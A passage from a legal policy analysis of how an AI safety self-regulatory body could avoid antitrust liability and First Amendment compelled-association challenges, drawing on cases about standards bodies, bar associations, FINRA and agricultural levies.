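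*Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985) limits both rulings. About a hundred office-supply shops jointly owned a wholesaler and shared its profits. They expelled one shop without a hearing, but it could still buy from the wholesaler at the usual prices. The Court refused to condemn the expulsion per se, holding that it could not do so unless the cooperative had market power or controlled something competitors needed. It also held that the lack of a hearing does not by itself violate antitrust law.

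A research club like the Frontier Model Forum can be selective about its members at little risk. Being selective is riskier for a body whose certificate developers need in order to rent chips, so its founders should write fair admission rules before they persuade cloud companies to rely on the certificate.

### Turning a safety standard against a competitor

Incumbents can also admit a rival and then write a standard that its product fails. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers publishes a safety code for boilers. In 1971 a small company, Hydrolevel, won a large customer from the leading maker of a device that shuts off a boiler when its water runs low. Hydrolevel's device had a time delay. A vice president of the leading company was also vice chairman of the society's committee on the subject. He and the committee's chairman helped write a question to the society about time delays,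 and the chairman drafted the reply, which went out on the society's letterhead and implied that the delay was unsafe. The leading company's sales staff showed the reply to customers.

In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), the Supreme Court held the society liable for a scheme that used its name against a company's competitor, although the society had gained nothing and its leaders had never approved the scheme. An AI body would similarly risk paying damages if a lab employee used its name against a rival lab. It should keep employees of competing labs away from decisions about a particular model, and have someone independent approve every official interpretation of a standard.

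*Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988) concerned a private association's vote on whether its electrical code, which many governments adopt as law, should allow plastic conduit (the pipe that protects wiring in buildings). Makers of steel conduit recruited 230 people to join the association and vote no at its annual meeting. The vote was held in the open, and the proposal failed 394 to 390.

The steel companies had followed the association's rules and argued that they were only trying to influence legislation, which antitrust law permits. The Court rejected this defense because people with a financial interest in the outcome had made the decision inside a private body. The steel makers were free to present evidence that plastic was dangerous, but not to pack the meeting. An AI body can make packing harder by closing the voting roll before a proposal appears and giving independent members a majority.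 It should also publish the evidence for each standard, because a developer of open models will suspect any test that only closed models can pass.

### When federal regulation displaces antitrust law

An SRO can escape antitrust suits if Congress has put its conduct under a federal regulator. In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), an investor sued because the exchange's members all charged fixed commissions, which would normally be price-fixing. The Court dismissed the suit because the SEC had the power to change the commissions and had been using it. In Silver's case, by contrast, the SEC had no power to review the exchange's order.

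*Credit Suisse v. Billing* (2007) extended this protection to investment banks that investors accused of jointly manipulating sales of new shares. The Court considered whether the SEC had authority over the conduct, whether it used that authority, whether antitrust courts might contradict it, and whether the conduct was central to the market it regulated. All four factors favored the banks. Lawyers call the result *implied immunity*, because Congress never expressly exempted the conduct. Congress could spare an AI body years of litigation by stating in the statute which decisions are exempt, and limiting the exemption to decisions the supervising agency can review.

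SAFA, as its sponsors were planning it in September, would have no such protection, because no agency would supervise it. The White House's request that the three labs agree on standards would not change this. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies argued that federal officials had known of and acquiesced in their scheme to raise gasoline prices, and the Court held that this gave them no immunity. SAFA could still operate lawfully, as many standards bodies do, but it would have to defend its decisions under ordinary antitrust law.

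A state could not easily supply the missing antitrust immunity. Practicing dentists held six of the eight seats on the board that regulated dentistry in North Carolina. When other businesses began whitening teeth at lower prices, the board sent them at least 47 letters ordering them to stop. In *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a board controlled by active competitors is immune only if the state actively supervises it. Someone outside the industry must review the substance of the board's decisions and be able to veto them. If California created an AI body and gave developers most of the votes, the body would be immune only if the state reviewed its refusals, not just appointed its members.

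### The safeguards Congress wrote for brokers

The brokers' statute makes membership compulsory but also gives brokers a right to join. Under the U.S. Code's *Registered securities associations*, an association's rules must let any registered broker become a member, with a few exceptions. Most of these cover firms that fall short of standards like FINRA's for capital, staff and conduct. The SEC can also order the association to refuse a firm whose record includes certain legal violations.

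The statute also bars the association from refusing a broker for doing too little of the relevant business or for having other businesses. A similar clause in an AI statute would stop large labs from rejecting a start-up for being small, or a chip company for also training models.

An association that refuses to admit a broker must tell it the specific grounds, hear its response and put the reasons in writing. On appeal, the SEC must overturn the refusal if its stated grounds are untrue or it burdens competition unnecessarily. The newspaper cooperative and the stock exchange that cut off Silver would have had trouble defending their decisions under this test.

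The association must also charge reasonable dues, divide them fairly, and give its members fair representation. At least one director must represent investors or the companies that issue securities and have no tie to a broker. The association's rules may not fix commissions or impose any burden on competition that the law's purposes do not require. The SEC must find that the association meets these conditions before registering it, so a would-be SRO cannot register while closed to rivals and promise to open up later.

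### The labs' request for an exemption

The AI labs wanted antitrust protection mainly so that they could slow down together. In June 2026, after Anthropic raised the possibility of a coordinated pause, Felstead (2026) warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that antitrust law might prevent one. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026) so that safety work could keep up. Godoy (2026) reports in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* that Amodei also wanted an exemption from the usual limits on cooperation among competitors. Sam Altman of OpenAI supported the slowdown, according to *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin 2026).

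A narrower proposal, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), was already before Congress. Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks and Representatives Bob Latta and George Whitesides introduced it on July 23. Its first exemption would let companies share information and assistance about listed dangers, including biological weapons, attacks on infrastructure, loss of human control and theft of models by countries such as China. Its second would let them agree to delay or limit the release, use or training of AI to reduce those dangers, if they first notify the Justice Department in writing.

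If a rival sued a company, the company would have to prove that it acted in good faith and for almost no other purpose. The Justice Department could still ask a court to stop an agreement likely to make the dangers worse.

Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, whose authors advised the bill's sponsors through the Law Reform Institute, sets out the case for the bill. Chinese laboratories were training models on American models' outputs, and the evidence was scattered among several companies. The Frontier Model Forum's director testified that, because of antitrust concerns, its members had been cautious in discussing how to identify the practice and had not discussed how to counter it. In late 2024 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which share antitrust enforcement, had also withdrawn their general guidelines on cooperation among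 competitors.

This is a good argument for letting labs warn each other about thefts, but it does not support letting them decide who may compete. The bill does not deal with admission to a membership body. The sponsors' summary, the Office of Sen. Adam Schiff's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026), lists boycotts as still illegal, but in the U.S. Senate text, the boycott clause limits only the exemption for sharing information. The exemption for delaying or limiting AI has no such clause and does not specify whose AI the companies may limit, which could matter to developers refused membership.

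A group of labs and cloud companies could therefore argue that it protects an agreement to deny service to someone else's model. Having to prove their motives would be a real obstacle, but their notice to the Justice Department would be confidential, so the target might not know about it. Congress could close the gap by applying the boycott clause to both exemptions and limiting the second to the companies' own models.

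The defense bill was another way to pass an antitrust exemption. Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the bill earlier in the year.

### Critics of an exemption

FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said in September that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek new regulations and an antitrust exemption together. He worried that regulation would keep new competitors out while the exemption let the incumbents cooperate. Godoy reports that Ferguson was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes a similar reaction from the administration. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request "a ruse".

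Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial pressure makes AI more dangerous, but notes that Anthropic was leading the race it proposed to slow. A company in the lead has an obvious interest in a slowdown. Amodei may be sincere, but this interest is a reason to have someone other than the leading labs decide how long a delay lasts and which developers it covers.

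Others think an antitrust exemption is unnecessary. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked antitrust experts whether labs that agree to slow down need special protection. Most opposed a formal exemption, though many wanted guidance from the agencies. One pointed to a long history of industries using safety as cover for anticompetitive standards.

The experts also disagreed about whether courts may count safety as a benefit. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low prices led to unsafe buildings. The Court refused to consider whether competition itself was harmful. An agreement among labs to delay their models looks uncomfortably similar to that ban. A certificate is easier to defend because it gives buyers information they can use to choose a safer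 product.

Labs have to worry about private suits as well as federal enforcers. A lawsuit in September accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (the former xAI) of illegally agreeing to slow AI development, potentially harming paying subscribers, according to KGTV's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). The suit doesn't prove that any agreement existed.

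### Protection under existing law

Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that labs already have more room to cooperate than the debate suggests. For example, a lab can describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge the plan. The FTC gives similar advisory opinions. Just Security objects that the letters and opinions often take months and do not stop private or state suits. The delay matters when a lab discovers an urgent threat, but it matters much less to a body like SAFA, which could submit its draft admission rules well before opening.

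The National Cooperative Research and Production Act offers a little more. As the Mercatus Center explains, it guarantees rule-of-reason treatment for standards bodies and limits damages for ventures that give proper notice. A standards body that gives notice must pay a successful plaintiff only for actual losses, instead of three times that amount. To qualify, the body needs open procedures, a balance of interests and an appeals process, so it has a reason to adopt safeguards that a rejected developer would want. The limit on damages covers the body but not the companies that take part in it.

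Thomas suggests a voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act. It would protect companies only for actions that follow its terms, and the attorney general would first have to find that a less anticompetitive agreement would not work. Such an agreement could soon cover joint testing, but its terms should bar members from using it to decide who gets chips.

### A start-up that cannot get a certificate

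Suppose three large labs run a certifying body like SAFA, with no statute behind it. Five cloud companies, which together rent out 90 percent of the available advanced chips, have contracted with the body to serve only developers it has certified. A start-up applies for certification. Two of the five people on the review panel work for the labs, and the panel votes three to two against the start-up. The panel writes only that the model "does not meet the standard". The cloud companies cut the start-up off, and it loses $60 million in profits over six months.

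To win an antitrust suit, the start-up must first prove an agreement. The contracts prove one here, but proof would be difficult if each cloud company had read a public list and decided independently to avoid uncertified developers. The 90 percent share also means that the body controls something competitors need, which is the kind of evidence that was missing in the stationers' case. A court might still apply the rule of reason, because testing models for safety has a plausible public benefit.

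The outcome would then depend on why the panel refused. If testers found that the model gave detailed help with growing a dangerous virus, and the labs' own models had passed the same test, the body would have a good defense. If one of those models had failed the test and received a certificate anyway, the safety explanation would be hard to believe. The start-up could also point out that both lab employees voted against it, and that it would have won two to one without them. If the start-up won in court, the labs and cloud companies could owe it $180 million plus legal fees.

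The body could have avoided most of this danger by using an independent panel, naming the failed test, and offering a prompt retest and an outside appeal. The contracts were also too broad. A cloud company could have stopped running the dangerous model while still renting the start-up the chips needed to fix the model.

The start-up's options would depend on the legal protection behind the body:

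| Protection | Can the start-up sue for damages? |
|---|---|
| None | Yes, for three times its losses |
| Business review letter | Yes, because the letter does not bind private plaintiffs |
| Notice as a standards body | Yes, though the body itself would owe only actual losses |
| Defense Production Act agreement | Probably not, if the refusal followed the agreement's terms |
| Schiff and Banks bill | Yes, unless the defendants gave notice and can prove a safety purpose |
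| Statute with a supervising agency | Probably not, but it can appeal to the agency |

Under such a statute, the start-up gives up a possible $180 million in return for an appeal, which is fair only if the agency decides before the start-up runs out of cash. The agency should therefore have a deadline of perhaps 30 days and the power to restore the start-up's access to chips while it decides.

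## Whether a firm can be made to join: compelled association in United States law

A statute can protect an SRO from antitrust suits, but a developer that does not want to join can challenge the statute under the First Amendment. The amendment protects the freedom to speak and to join with others, and the Supreme Court has long held that it also protects the freedom not to. *Compelled association* is the legal term for being forced by law to join or pay for a private group.

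The developer would argue that joining a group is a form of association, so a law requiring membership takes away a protected choice. Dues pay for whatever the group publishes, so requiring them makes each member support opinions it may reject. The government can require membership or dues only if it has a strong enough reason. Courts disagree most about how strong that reason must be when the group exists to regulate a trade. Many of their decisions concern lawyers.

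### Compulsory bar dues

In many states, lawyers must belong to the state bar association to practice. Trayton Lathrop, a Wisconsin lawyer, paid his $15 dues under protest and sued to get them back because the bar lobbied for laws he opposed. In *Lathrop v. Donohue* (1961), the Supreme Court ruled against him. The plurality reasoned that membership required nothing of Lathrop except the dues, and that Wisconsin could make lawyers share the cost of improving legal services. They did not decide whether the bar could spend his money on causes he opposed.

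The Court answered that question in *Keller v. State Bar of California* (1990). A bar may spend compulsory dues only on germane work, meaning work with a real connection to regulating the profession or improving legal services. It may spend them on disciplining lawyers but not on campaigning for gun control. The Court did not decide whether a lawyer could refuse to belong to a bar that took political positions, even if the bar refunded the money it spent on those positions.

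The rule in *Keller* came from an earlier case about public-sector unions, which the Court overruled in *Janus v. AFSCME* (2018). Mark Janus, an Illinois state employee, did not belong to the union that bargained for him but had to pay it about $45 a month. The fee covered bargaining and related work, not election campaigns. The Court still held it unconstitutional, because bargaining with a government involves speech on public questions such as how much it should spend. It also held that stopping non-members from benefiting for free was not a strong enough reason to make them pay.

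Under *Janus*, a legislature writing an AI statute would do better to justify compulsory membership by explaining how an untested model could hurt the public than by pointing to the $400 million that a holdout gains when its competitors delay their models.

The Cato Institute's *Crowe v. Oregon State Bar* argues that *Janus* called *Lathrop* and *Keller* into question. Judge Don Willett of the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit made a similar point in 2021. He wrote that the Supreme Court had overruled the union cases behind those decisions or "seriously called their reasoning into question", according to Biz New Orleans' *Appeals Court Allows 1st Amendment Lawsuit Against Louisiana Bar to Continue*. But lower courts still have to follow *Keller*, because *Janus* did not overrule it. The Court also gave a reason to treat bars differently from unions in *Harris v. Quinn* (2014), another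 union case, explaining that states have a strong interest in making lawyers, rather than the public, pay for policing lawyers' ethics. An SRO could make the same argument about AI developers.

### Where the appeals courts disagree

In *McDonald v. Longley* (2021), the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, took up the question that *Keller* had left open. It held that Texas could not make objecting lawyers join its bar while the bar did work that was not germane. The court gave Texas three ways to comply, according to ABA Journal's *Mandatory bar in Texas violates lawyers' First Amendment rights, 5th Circuit rules*. The bar could stop the non-germane work. The state could regulate lawyers directly and leave the bar voluntary, as New York does. Or it could copy California, whose compulsory bar now concentrates on regulation while a voluntary association does much of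 the rest.

Two years later the same court ruled for Randy Boudreaux, a Louisiana lawyer whose bar had posted wellness advice, a link to an article on student debt and a rainbow flag. The court found the connection between wellness advice and legal services too loose, even though healthier lawyers may well serve their clients better. It warned against turning "a mandatory bar association into a mandatory news mouthpiece", as quoted in ABA Journal's *Mandatory bar violated First Amendment by posting rainbow flag, wellness advice*. Louisiana could not make Boudreaux join or pay for the time being, though Newsday (2023) notes that the ruling seemed to let the state restore the requirement if the bar stopped making such statements.

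The Ninth Circuit, which covers California and Oregon, has been more forgiving. Oregon's bar magazine published statements that included criticism of President Trump. Daniel Crowe, an Oregon lawyer, objected, and the bar refunded his $1.12 share of the cost, plus three cents in interest, according to the Goldwater Institute, which represented him. In August 2024 the court held that the bar had violated his freedom of association despite the refund, because readers could reasonably take the statements to represent Oregon's lawyers. *Ore. Lawyer Challenges Forced Bar Membership At High Court* (Keckley 2025) reports that the court also said a disclaimer could be enough to fix the problem. Crowe could seek an order against the bar's officers but not damages from the bar itself, which the court treated as an arm of the state (Right Now Oregon's *Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals Issues Ruling in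 Crowe* (2024)).

Crowe asked the Supreme Court to decide whether a bar's unrelated activities always make compulsory membership unconstitutional, and to reconsider *Keller*. SCOTUSblog's *Crowe v. State Bar of Oregon* shows that the Court declined the case on June 30, 2025. The Court therefore ruled on neither question, leaving *Keller* and the disagreement between the appeals courts in place.

### Levies on fruit, mushrooms and beef

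Farm businesses have brought similar cases against levies that pay for advertising. In *Glickman v. Wileman Brothers* (1997), the Supreme Court upheld a levy on California growers of peaches, plums and nectarines. Federal rules already restricted how the growers could market their fruit, and the advertising was a small part of that regulatory program.

*United States v. United Foods* (2001) reached the opposite result. A federal law made mushroom companies pay up to a cent a pound, mostly for advertisements that promoted mushrooms in general. United Foods wanted to tell customers that its own mushrooms were better than other companies'. The Court struck down the levy because it supported no wider program. The companies were otherwise free to compete, and the law made them cooperate on little besides the advertisements.

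An AI SRO that tested models, inspected security and fined developers would have the wider regulatory program that the mushroom council lacked, so compulsory dues for that work should be fairly safe from a First Amendment challenge. Dues collected mainly to reassure the public about AI would be about as vulnerable as the mushroom council's.

Cattle producers pay a levy of a dollar a head, which partly funds advertisements with the slogan "Beef. It's What's for Dinner." In *Johanns v. Livestock Marketing Association* (2005), the Supreme Court upheld the levy even though some producers disliked the message. The Secretary of Agriculture had final approval over every word, so the Court treated the advertisements as the government's own speech. It reasoned that cattle producers had no more right to refuse to pay for that speech than taxpayers, who often have to fund government speech they disagree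 with.

An SRO could try the same defense. It would work best for rules that the supervising agency had reviewed and approved, and would be much weaker for a report or blog post that the agency never saw. In *Keller*, California's bar argued that it was a government agency and could speak like one, but the Court disagreed, partly because lawyers' dues paid for the bar and its role was mostly to advise.

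Congress could require the agency to approve everything the SRO published. The SRO could then never warn the public about a danger the administration wanted to play down.

### Whether a company has the same right

United Foods was a company, so companies can object to being made to pay for speech, but their right not to join a group is less clear. In *Roberts v. United States Jaycees* (1984), which let Minnesota require a business and civic club to admit women, Justice Sandra Day O'Connor wrote separately that the Constitution gives commercial associations only minimal protection. If courts adopted that view, a developer would have to show that membership tied it to a message rather than merely subjecting it to regulation.

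Alpine Securities, the Utah broker that FINRA expelled, and its affiliate Scottsdale Capital Advisors argued in their *2nd Amended Complaint against FINRA* (2023) that the law forced them to join, fund and support an organization with which they might not agree. They complained that FINRA paid its chief executive over ten times as much as the head of the SEC and was biased against firms dealing in the shares of very small companies. These complaints concerned FINRA's spending and enforcement, not opinions it had published.

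Most of Alpine's constitutional claims relied on rights that restrict only the government. This was an obstacle because courts have repeatedly held that FINRA is private, as FINRA's *Order Denying Respondent's Motion to Dismiss on Constitutional Grounds* (2026) recounts in another case. The association claim avoided this obstacle because a federal statute makes brokers join. In an order archived by Justia, the court in Alpine's case treated that claim as unrelated to whether FINRA was part of the government.

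Judge Howell (2023), in *Scottsdale Capital Advisors Corporation v. Financial Industry Regulatory Authority*, still refused to halt FINRA's case against Alpine. The government had argued that Alpine identified no expressive purpose for avoiding FINRA. Howell did not need to decide that question, because the need to hold every broker to the same standards outweighed any right Alpine had. Howell applied *Keller* to the dues and found no evidence that FINRA spent money on anything unrelated to its purpose; salaries, however high, are an ordinary cost of running an organization.

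This was an early ruling on an emergency motion, issued six days after the hearing, and part of its reasoning is thin. The test Howell quoted requires the government to show that it could not achieve its aim by means "significantly less restrictive" of the freedom to associate. Howell discussed no alternatives, although the SEC had directly supervised brokers outside NASD until 1983. The government could reply that Congress had tried that arrangement and abandoned it.

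On April 23, 2026, Howell dismissed the whole lawsuit, including the First Amendment claim, according to AltsWire's *Court Dismisses Alpine's Constitutional Challenge to FINRA Authority*. One of Alpine's lawyers said the firm would appeal to the D.C. Circuit (Financial Planning's *Alpine to appeal latest defeat in challenge of FINRA's constitutionality*).

An AI developer might have a better claim than Alpine. Developers disagree in public about how dangerous AI is and whether the government should slow it down, so a developer could plausibly object to the message of a safety body. FINRA has so many members that few people would attribute its statements to any one broker. If an AI SRO had a dozen famous members, the public might assume they all agreed with it. A board with an independent majority, as Thomas proposes, would make that assumption less reasonable, though a member could then complain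 about paying for a body it did not control.

The government would also have a stronger reason to compel membership if an untested model could otherwise help someone make a biological weapon. Its case would be weakest on whether testing requires membership. A developer could accept that every model needs a test and still object to having to join an association to be tested, since power companies follow NERC's standards without being members.

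A foreign developer may have no claim, because the Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign organizations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights. An American subsidiary could still sue on its own behalf.

### Conditions on contracts and benefits

Instead of requiring membership, Congress could offer contracts or legal protection only to developers that joined. A developer can turn down a contract, but the First Amendment still limits what the government may demand in return for one.

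The main case is *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013). Congress funded private groups to fight HIV and AIDS abroad, on two conditions. The groups could not use the money to promote legalizing prostitution, and they had to adopt a policy explicitly opposing prostitution. Some groups feared that the policy would make it harder to work with prostitutes, who were among the people they most needed to reach.

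The Court considered only the policy requirement and struck it down. The government may decide what its money pays for, but it may not use the money to control what a group says outside the program. The requirement controlled that outside speech because a group could not hold one view when spending government money and another when spending its own.

Suppose the Defense Department wants to buy an AI model for $50 million. These conditions carry increasing risk:

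| Condition | Likely result |
|---|---|
| The model passes the SRO's safety test | Safe, because it defines what the department is buying |
| The developer tests all its models | Probably safe as a rule about conduct, but it reaches beyond the purchase |
| The developer joins the SRO and pays dues that also fund lobbying | Doubtful, because it makes the developer support speech unrelated to the purchase |
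| The developer publicly endorses the SRO's policy positions | Very likely unconstitutional |

The same reasoning applies to benefits such as protection from lawsuits. A state can offer the protection to any developer whose model passes an outside review, without asking the developer to join or fund anything. Thomas's procurement proposal avoids the problem too, because it does not require membership.

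### Drafting a requirement that can survive

Challenges to the power that Congress delegates to a private body are a separate and probably larger threat. Morgan (2026), for example, argues in *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI* that FINRA's officers lack constitutional appointments.

Against a compelled-association claim, a drafter has several choices:

| Choice | What it buys | What it costs |
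|---|---|---|
| Registration instead of membership | Nobody has to join | Registered firms may have no vote |
| Dues limited to regulation | Firms don't pay for unrelated opinions | Careful accounts, and disputes over what counts |
| No lobbying by the SRO | Far fewer such disputes | Congress hears less from the SRO's experts |
| A separate trade association | Firms that want a political voice have one | Fewer firms share the bill |
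| A disclaimer on publications | May satisfy the Ninth Circuit | Very little, but it may not satisfy the Fifth |

Suppose an AI SRO has 12 members who pay equal dues to fund its $100 million budget, or about $8.3 million each. Besides testing models, it publishes four policy papers. The first proposes a standard form for accident reports, which is clearly part of regulating developers. The second advises Congress on where to set the coverage threshold. This is lobbying, but it is probably germane too because it concerns which companies the SRO regulates.

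The third paper calls for tighter controls on chip exports. The SRO could argue that chips determine who can build dangerous models, but the controls would mainly regulate chip sellers. The fourth supports higher unemployment benefits for workers replaced by AI, which may be good policy but has nothing to do with supervising developers. Almost any subject can be linked to AI somehow, just as wellness can be linked to good lawyering, and a court that rejected the wellness link may well reject the link to AI.

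If the last two papers and the lobbying for them cost $3 million, each member's share is $250,000. The SRO could refund that amount to any member that objected, which would resolve the objection to dues under *Keller*. A disclaimer might then satisfy the Ninth Circuit. But a developer based in Texas could sue there and argue that the papers make membership itself unconstitutional, even if it receives a refund. A national body should therefore plan for the Fifth Circuit's stricter rule.

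The simplest solution is to move the last two papers to a voluntary trade association. If eight of the 12 developers joined it, each would pay $375,000, and the other four could publish the opposite view. The Frontier Model Forum might suit this role if a different body became the SRO. The association and the SRO would need separate staff, names and accounts, or an objector could argue that compulsory dues were still paying for the lobbying.

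This need not silence the SRO's experts. The statute could require them to answer technical questions from Congress and the supervising agency, including questions about chips. The agency could then publish its own recommendations, which would be government speech.

Registration goes further because it removes the duty to join. In *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), the Supreme Court upheld a law that pressed universities to let military recruiters onto their campuses, reasoning that law schools had to deal with the recruiters but not accept them as members. A registered developer would likewise have to deal with the SRO's inspectors without being a member. It would still pay a fee, which the law should limit to the cost of tests, inspections and enforcement.

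Congress could also combine registration and membership. It could put every covered developer under the safety rules and let any of them join the SRO if it wanted a vote. If Congress instead made membership compulsory, it should add a fallback clause under which the supervising agency enforces the same rules against any developer that a court excuses from joining. Without that clause, a developer that objected only to the SRO's lobbying could also escape its safety tests.
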